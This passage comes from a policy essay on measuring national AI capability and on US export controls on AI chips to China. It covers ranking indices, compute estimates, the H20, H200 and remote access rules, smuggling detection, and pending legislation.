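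Changing the indicators also changes countries' ranks. The 2024 edition ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. Outlook Business, reporting on the newer edition, puts them sixth and seventh for the same year. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) introduced a revised set of indicators, which probably explains the difference. India's jump from seventh to third would have been a rise of one place from its original rank of fourth.

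A single score is still useful because it gives readers without time for 42 charts a rough idea of which countries are active, and it can draw attention to smaller ones such as Singapore. By publishing its weights, the Stanford team also states what it considers important, whereas a commentator who picks three favourite statistics weights them without saying so. Because the data are public, critics can test other weights.

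The case against is stronger when the goal is to judge AI capability. Averaging lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another, so a country with 100 for research and 0 for compute gets the same score as one with 50 for each, although only the second could train a large model. The 2024 edition's infrastructure pillar used internet speed, exports of semiconductor parts and the Top500 list of supercomputers, but no count of AI chips. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022. When a country had no data for an indicator, the tool gave it the median value, so a weak country could score higher by not reporting. The tool also left out business use of AI because surveys covered too few countries. Several of its indicators, such as the number of AI laws passed, have little to do with capability.

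The most important information lost in a combined score is where a country is strong and where it is weak. China is first in papers and far behind in compute, and anyone who wants to understand its models needs to know both. Its score of 36.95 points could also come from middling results in every area.

### Early signals and independent ones

The indicators also differ in timing. Training researchers takes years, and a data centre is visible from space long before it opens. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, though it later cut this to weeks. If a large training run takes another three months and testing one or two more, a chip delivery can precede the resulting model by half a year or more. Scores on capability tests come after the release, followed by downloads and revenue. Citations and most patent counts come last.

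A paper on a training method can appear well before the model that makes the method famous. DeepSeek published the method behind R1 11 months before R1's release. But a paper that describes a finished model appears with the model or after it.

An early signal is useful only if the data arrive promptly. Stanford HAI published its count of 2024 papers in 2026, when DeepSeek's methods were no longer new. But Taiwanese figures for chip exports to Malaysia were available within two weeks. For China, some early signals are missing altogether. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of computing clusters planned up to 2030 because too little is known about its plans.

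The later indicators move in jumps. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. China's compute cannot have changed much in a month, but Zhipu had released a new model. Such a drop is weak evidence of a trend until other releases follow.

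Agreement between two indicators is weaker evidence when both could be wrong for the same reason. If two estimates each have a one in five chance of being badly wrong, both will be wrong only one time in 25 when their errors are unrelated, but one time in five when both errors come from the same figures. The Federal Reserve's chart of computing clusters uses Epoch AI's data, so it cannot confirm that data. The Vibrancy Tool also takes its count of notable models from Epoch AI. Paper counts and conference samples overlap less directly, but both miss researchers who never publish.

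Two methods of estimating OpenAI's compute give broadly similar answers. The first starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The second divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services by a plausible hourly price per chip. Because one method relies on an assumed power per chip and the other on an assumed price, an error in either assumption would affect only one estimate.

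For China, the closest equivalent is ChinaTalk's two estimates, one based on supply and one on demand, which both came to 2.8 million H100e. Satellite images of cooling equipment could provide a third estimate if analysts covered enough sites. Errors in smugglers' sales figures would not affect the images, but analysts would still need sales data to work out which chips the sites contained.

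## What tracking can and cannot tell export policy

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports with both civilian and military uses, calls for much of the evidence that trackers collect. Before officials control an emerging technology under the Act, they must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. Congress also noted in the Act that controls by one country alone tend to work less well when foreign suppliers sell the same item widely.

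However, officials do not have to publish their answers, so outsiders often have to guess what evidence lay behind a decision. BIS has issued its AI chip rules under broader powers in the Act, which also let it skip the usual public consultation. It did so again in November 2026 with a 132-page rule, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

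### When foreign suppliers undercut a control

BIS's regulations define foreign availability narrowly. The target country must actually be able to get an item of comparable quality from non-American sources in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

Foreign availability is hard to judge for the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia designed for China. Huawei's 910B has more than twice the H20's rated speed, so by that measure China already had a better domestic chip. But the H20 has more than twice the 910B's memory bandwidth, which is an advantage when running models. Quantity is also hard to judge, since estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from the equivalent of 70,000 H100s to 550,000. An official might find foreign availability using the highest estimate but not the lowest. Nvidia's B200 is easier to judge, because even Huawei's newer 910C has less than a third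 of its rated speed.

Foreign availability also depends partly on the controls themselves. Huawei used imported memory and processor dies from TSMC, so tighter controls on those supplies reduce the number of chips it can offer as substitutes. Foreign availability is simpler to judge for AI models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so controlling American models that are no better would deny China very little.

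### From chip limits to checks on customers

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and therefore escaped the limit. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for data exchange and set limits mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

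TPP = rated speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800  H20: 296 × 8 ≈ 2,370

The limit for a chip of the H20's size was 2,400, so Nvidia had stayed just below it. To write such a rule, officials have to know which properties of a chip restrict what a developer can do with it. They can read the rated speed off a specification sheet, but that speed did not show how useful the H20 would be for running models.

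The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required far more knowledge of other countries. It would have sorted all countries into tiers and limited most of them to 790 million TPP each over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for trusted companies. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 215,000 chips, more than four times the limit. But many were probably going into servers for other countries, so import data could not have shown whether Malaysia was over its cap. BIS never had to settle this, because exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*), and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

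In April 2025, the US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. By July, the government had assured Nvidia that it would grant them. Neither the chip nor Huawei's output could have changed enough in three months to explain the reversal, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Better tracking would probably not have changed that decision.

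In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), include a cap on volume:

shipments to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × shipments for use in the United States

For every 100 H200s shipped for American use, up to 50 may go to China. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong count as exports to China because BIS treats the city as part of China. If Nvidia sent them all under this policy, it must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s for use in the United States. Nvidia can check this in its records, but outsiders would need sales figures by product and country, which Nvidia does not publish.

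The cap also does not specify who uses the American chips. If a Chinese company rents an H200 in Virginia, that chip would apparently count as American use and so raise the cap for China by half an H200.

On 31 May, Commerce issued guidance confirming that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when they are located elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026). Lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026). The guidance did not stop those companies from renting chips that others owned. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on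 Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exemption when it took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre abroad that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be anywhere abroad, although Johnson describes the restriction as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

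"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre could rent about 750 H100s, or 300 B200s, to Chinese customers and stay within the limit. That is small compared with frontier clusters but still useful. At the training speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s could have completed Kimi K2 Thinking's final training run in about 160 days.

The new restriction does not cover data centres in the United States. A December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, cited by Rogelberg, estimates that these provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American chips. Most of this is ByteDance renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, although the estimate's range is very wide, from 10,000 to 200,000. The 60,000 figure is roughly 200 times the limit for a data centre abroad.

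| Decision | What officials needed to know | Best indicator | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, 2022 and 2023 | Which chip properties limit AI work | Tests of chips on real models | Designers aim just below the limit |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | How much compute each country has | Chip sales and import records | Chips in transit look like chips in use |
| H20 ban and reversal, 2025 | Whether China had a good substitute | Huawei's output and chip performance | Output estimates differ up to eightfold |
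| H200 policy, 2026 | How many H200s go to American users | Nvidia's sales records | A buyer in America may serve a Chinese user |
| Remote access rule, 2026 | Who uses a data centre, and for what | Cloud contracts and ownership records | Front companies and changes of use |
| Licences for five countries, 2026 | Where chips leave the legal supply chain | Seizures, audits and mirror statistics | Smugglers move to other countries |

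The later decisions needed evidence about customers and uses, which outsiders find much harder to collect than evidence about chips.

### Why these five countries

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but it gives no figures there or in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

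Public evidence supports most of the list. For Malaysia, it includes the gap in trade records and the seizure of servers at the country's main airport. The alleged buyer of $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers was based in Thailand, and Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia's auditors struggled to find, was based in Singapore. The evidence for Indonesia is thinner and consists mainly of suspiciously expensive servers in its trade with China.

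Brazil is an unusual entry on a list of smuggling hubs. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the rule neither names any Brazilian company nor presents specific evidence of diversion there. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) suggests that the most likely reason for the rule is a data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If so, officials may have been less worried about smuggling than about a Chinese company using chips in Brazil. BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses TikTok's videos, from the remote access restriction, so a licence requirement for the whole country might let BIS review chips that it otherwise could not. This is a guess, but it would explain why Brazil is on the list.

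BIS may have good evidence that it cannot publish without harming investigations. It is less clear how much the rule relies on such evidence, because BIS stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS officials may still have supplied the facts.

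Because no reasons have been published, a Brazilian company that wants to object before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027 does not know which claim to answer. Meanwhile, its competitors headquartered in the United States can import the same chips without the new licence if the required monthly reports are filed. Queiroz points out that Brazil's planned public supercomputer, which could need thousands of AI chips, may require American approval too.

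### What would have happened without controls

Measuring the effect of an export control requires comparing China's actual progress with the progress it would have made without the control. Trackers can only estimate the latter, and small changes in their assumptions can make the effect look large or negligible.

On the rough scale from the previous section, where the frontier moves forward tenfold in a year, a cut in a follower's compute adds this much to its lag:

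added lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(factor by which compute is cut)

If the controls have halved the compute available to Chinese developers, they would have added 12 × 0.30 ≈ 3.6 months to the lag. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at its release, so without the controls it might have been less than a month behind. If the controls cut compute to a quarter, they would have added 7.2 months, and on this scale K3 would have been ahead of the American frontier without them. That seems unlikely, which suggests that the controls had a smaller effect on K3's developer or that the scale is too simple. A halving is quite plausible, but an added lag of 3.6 months would be hard to detect in a series that has ranged from four to 14 months.

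This series can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls, because it begins in January 2023, three months after the first rule. The rule's effects were also gradual. DeepSeek's parent company had bought its 10,000 A100s before the rule, and Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 for another year.

Comparing China with another country does not help much either. France could buy American chips freely, yet its best model was about 13 months behind in April 2026. A long lag can therefore have causes other than export controls. But France has fewer researchers, smaller technology companies and a different investment market, so its lag does not show where China would be without controls.

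Comparisons between companies are more promising. The November rule will affect some Chinese developers more than others because they depend to different degrees on chips in Southeast Asia. Analysts could estimate that dependence now, predict which companies will fall furthest behind, and check the prediction in late 2027. The comparison is complicated because ByteDance can move work to American data centres, and a developer may replace rented chips with smuggled ones. Still, testing a prediction would provide stronger evidence than explaining a model's quality after its release.

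Export control officials could do the same with their own rules. BIS could state, when it issues a rule, what it expects to happen to Chinese compute and what result would count as failure. That would not reveal the world without the control, but it would stop officials from treating every outcome as a success. (A large lag can seem to prove that controls work, and a small one that they need to be tighter.)

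### Decisions that outrun the data

Tests may not show the November rule's full effect until late 2027. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A developer that loses access then may already have finished training its next model, and chips can take half a year or more to produce a new one.

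The H20 ban lasted only three months, so no capability test could have shown its effects before the government reversed it. Customs records could have shown a drop in shipments, which would have confirmed that exporters obeyed the ban but not that it hurt Chinese developers.

A fixed limit gets looser every year. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, a training run that 758 H100s could complete in 160 days would take them only 64 days a year later. BIS could lower its limit each year to compensate, but it would need a reliable measure of algorithmic progress. An error in this measure would either let through powerful clusters or force data centres to seek licences for harmless work.

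Companies also plan data centres years ahead and object to limits that keep changing. A sensible compromise might be for BIS to fix the limit for a year and publish the evidence it will use to revise it. This would give operators some certainty, but Chinese customers would also know how much to rent before the next revision.

### Signals that people learn to avoid

An indicator is most informative before the people it tracks know that officials are watching it. Once licences or prosecutions depend on it, those people have a reason to hide the activity it measures or move it elsewhere. For example, China withdrew from the Top500 list after American sanctions.

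The November rule creates several such incentives. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five separate data centres and stay below the limit at every one. BIS anticipated this and adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. Unlinked sites would be a poor substitute for a single cluster in a large training run, but they would work well enough for answering users' questions or running many small experiments.

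Smugglers can also move their routes to other countries. Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Fortune that networks would probably shift from Southeast Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records might then shrink even if the number of smuggled chips stayed the same, and an official who watched only Malaysia would wrongly conclude that the new licences had worked.

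A fall in discovered smuggling is just as ambiguous. Take the earlier simplified estimate, which divides known smuggling by the detection rate, and suppose that smugglers become more careful:

Before: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 H100e  After: 75,000 ÷ 0.10 = 750,000 H100e

If the detection rate fell from 25 to 10 per cent, known smuggling could halve while total smuggling rose by a quarter. Epoch AI's plausible range for the detection rate includes both figures, so the known cases alone could not rule this out.

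In May 2025, BIS gave companies a list of warning signs of diversion, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes. Honest sellers need such a list because they see the orders first, but smugglers can also read it and prepare better paperwork. BIS loses less by announcing that it uses satellite images and random inspections, because a buyer cannot easily hide a large data centre's heat or guess which servers an inspector will ask to see.

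### Users hidden by national totals

BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. National compute totals are a poor guide to whether it succeeds. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes are about 0.003 per cent of the compute thought to be in China at the end of 2025, so officials could halve that total without affecting those buyers.

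A large total may also include much compute that poses no security risk. Some of the chips ByteDance rents in the United States may serve TikTok's American business, of which it still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than a Chinese AI laboratory. The exemption for recommendation systems reflects this difference, but it requires BIS to know both who has rented the chips and what they are being used for, which can change quickly.

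Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia shows how different parts of the November rule depend on the provider's nationality, the customer's nationality and what the chips are used for. Oracle is American, so it can avoid the country licence if the monthly reports are filed. It may still need a licence because ByteDance is Chinese, unless the cluster is used only to recommend videos.

More precise national totals would not solve this problem. If Epoch AI narrowed its range for smuggled compute to within 10 per cent, officials would know better how well enforcement works, but they would still not know who had the chips. A single contract or serial number can be more useful for a decision about one buyer than a perfect national estimate.

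### Whether the controls work

People who want tighter export controls and people who want fewer often cite the same data. Supporters of controls emphasise China's shortage of compute, which Huawei's output (under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026) does little to relieve. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, at considerable legal risk to the sellers, which the companies would have little reason to do if they could get enough good chips at home. Pilz says of the American chips they rent, "It's still the best thing they can get their hands on." Supporters therefore see smuggling and renting as reasons to enforce the controls better.

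Critics of export controls look at who supplies the Chinese market. Huawei overtook Nvidia there in 2025, measured by the combined rated speed of the chips each supplied. In October of that year, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He had called the controls a failure in May, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies and their government to develop chips faster. If Huawei uses its protected home market to pay for better chips, the United States could end up with a stronger competitor and less influence over what China buys.

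Supporters answer that China was already spending heavily on chipmaking years before the 2022 rule, and that Huawei's output depends on how many advanced processor dies and how much memory it can get, not on finding more customers. If so, selling more Nvidia chips to China would do little to reduce Huawei's production.

This reply is convincing for the next year or two but less so for the next ten. Companies build factories based on the sales they expect after the factories open, so controls could raise Chinese investment now and output much later. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval suggest that the Chinese government is willing to go without good foreign chips to protect demand for domestic ones. But it might have done so even without American controls, and customs records cannot show whether the controls influenced its decision.

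How much American chipmakers lose in sales, which is disputed, also depends on the period. The charges that Nvidia took for the H20 and AMD for the MI308 were real losses. But CNAS argues that American companies could not get enough chips in 2026. While that shortage lasts, a factory slot that Nvidia does not use for China can go to another customer, so the continuing loss of sales should be small. It would grow if supply caught up with demand. Chinese developers that had rewritten their software for Huawei's chips might also be slow to return, even if the controls ended.

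The evidence from models is the hardest to interpret. Critics can point out that Kimi K3 came within five months of the frontier nearly four years after the first rule. Supporters can reply that it might have caught up completely with more chips, and that the gap has since widened. The calculation above shows that controls that halved Chinese compute could be consistent with either view.

There is a strong case that export controls reduce China's access to compute. It is plausible but much less certain that they have kept Chinese models further behind, and critics' claim that they speed up Chinese chipmaking may take years to test. A large rise in Huawei's output despite the limits on equipment and memory would strengthen that claim. If output stayed flat while Nvidia remained shut out of China, it would be hard to argue that the controls had helped Huawei much.

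### Cloud checks, reports and analysts

Data centre operators must now investigate their customers and who owns or controls them. Queiroz notes that this requirement covers companies that look independent but develop models for a Chinese firm. Such checks would fill the biggest gap in estimates of rented compute. They work best when a customer rents a large cluster for a long time, because the operator negotiates a contract and can ask who is paying. A shell company that rents a few hundred chips by the hour is much harder to identify.

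The operator has an incentive not to look closely, because it earns money from the customer and needs a licence only if it finds a problem. BIS could counter this by comparing the operator's answers with bank and company records, or by asking several operators about the same customer. Handing over such records raises privacy concerns, especially for companies with no connection to China. Requiring operators to report only contracts above a certain size would reduce those concerns while still covering most of the compute.

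BIS should soon benefit from the monthly reports required under the American exemption, which must identify the chips, their processing power, the quantities and the recipients. Together with licence applications from everyone else, these reports could give BIS a nearly complete count of the advanced chips that legally enter the five countries. BIS would still need inspections or location checks to know whether the chips stayed there. It could also publish totals for each country a few months later, without naming companies, so that trackers could correct their estimates at little risk to anyone's business secrets.

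Chip factories are another good place to collect data because there are so few of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added reporting on chipmakers' newer customers. The House Select Committee on competition with China still sees a gap. In a letter to BIS, it asked the agency to restore a separate worldwide licence requirement for exports by chip factories and packaging companies, and welcomed plans to hire more enforcement staff (Select Committee, 2026).

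New data are of little use if nobody has time to read them. Suppose that BIS receives reports on 10,000 shipments a year and that smugglers divert 100 of them. A computer program flags 90 of those 100, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest shipments:

correct flags: 90  false flags: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only about 15 per cent of the flags are correct. If analysts can investigate 200 flags a year, chosen at random, they will find about 31 of the diverted shipments. Twice as many analysts would find about 62. Better data that halved the number of false flags would let the original team find about 53. Under these assumptions, hiring would help BIS slightly more than better data.

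Even good evidence has no effect if the government decides not to act on it. In 2025, BIS added 143 companies and other organisations to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named buyers. It added none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Reports of smuggling continued during those months. The United States had agreed to a trade truce with China in November 2025 and suspended a rule that extended the list to subsidiaries, so diplomacy is a more likely explanation than a lack of suspects.

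### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon make some of these choices. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which covers location checks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). That article cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. On 9 December, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

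As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. Members would need evidence about individual buyers within weeks. BIS has most of that evidence, so the quality of the review would depend on what BIS shared with Congress.

The MATCH Act aims to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Foreign availability matters here because an American ban achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company can sell a similar machine. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published an amendment with the same aim, which would require officials to identify the most important equipment within 90 days and then every year for five years. The Pentagon's critical-technologies list went out of date, and a yearly review could keep the same thing from happening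 to the equipment list if Congress also paid for the staff.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over the remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it in January 2026, but it is not among the three export bills reported to be in the defence bill. BIS has since restricted much remote access under its existing powers, but the November rule works by controlling shipments of chips to foreign data centres, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Act could let BIS control ByteDance's use of chips in the American data centres it rents. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
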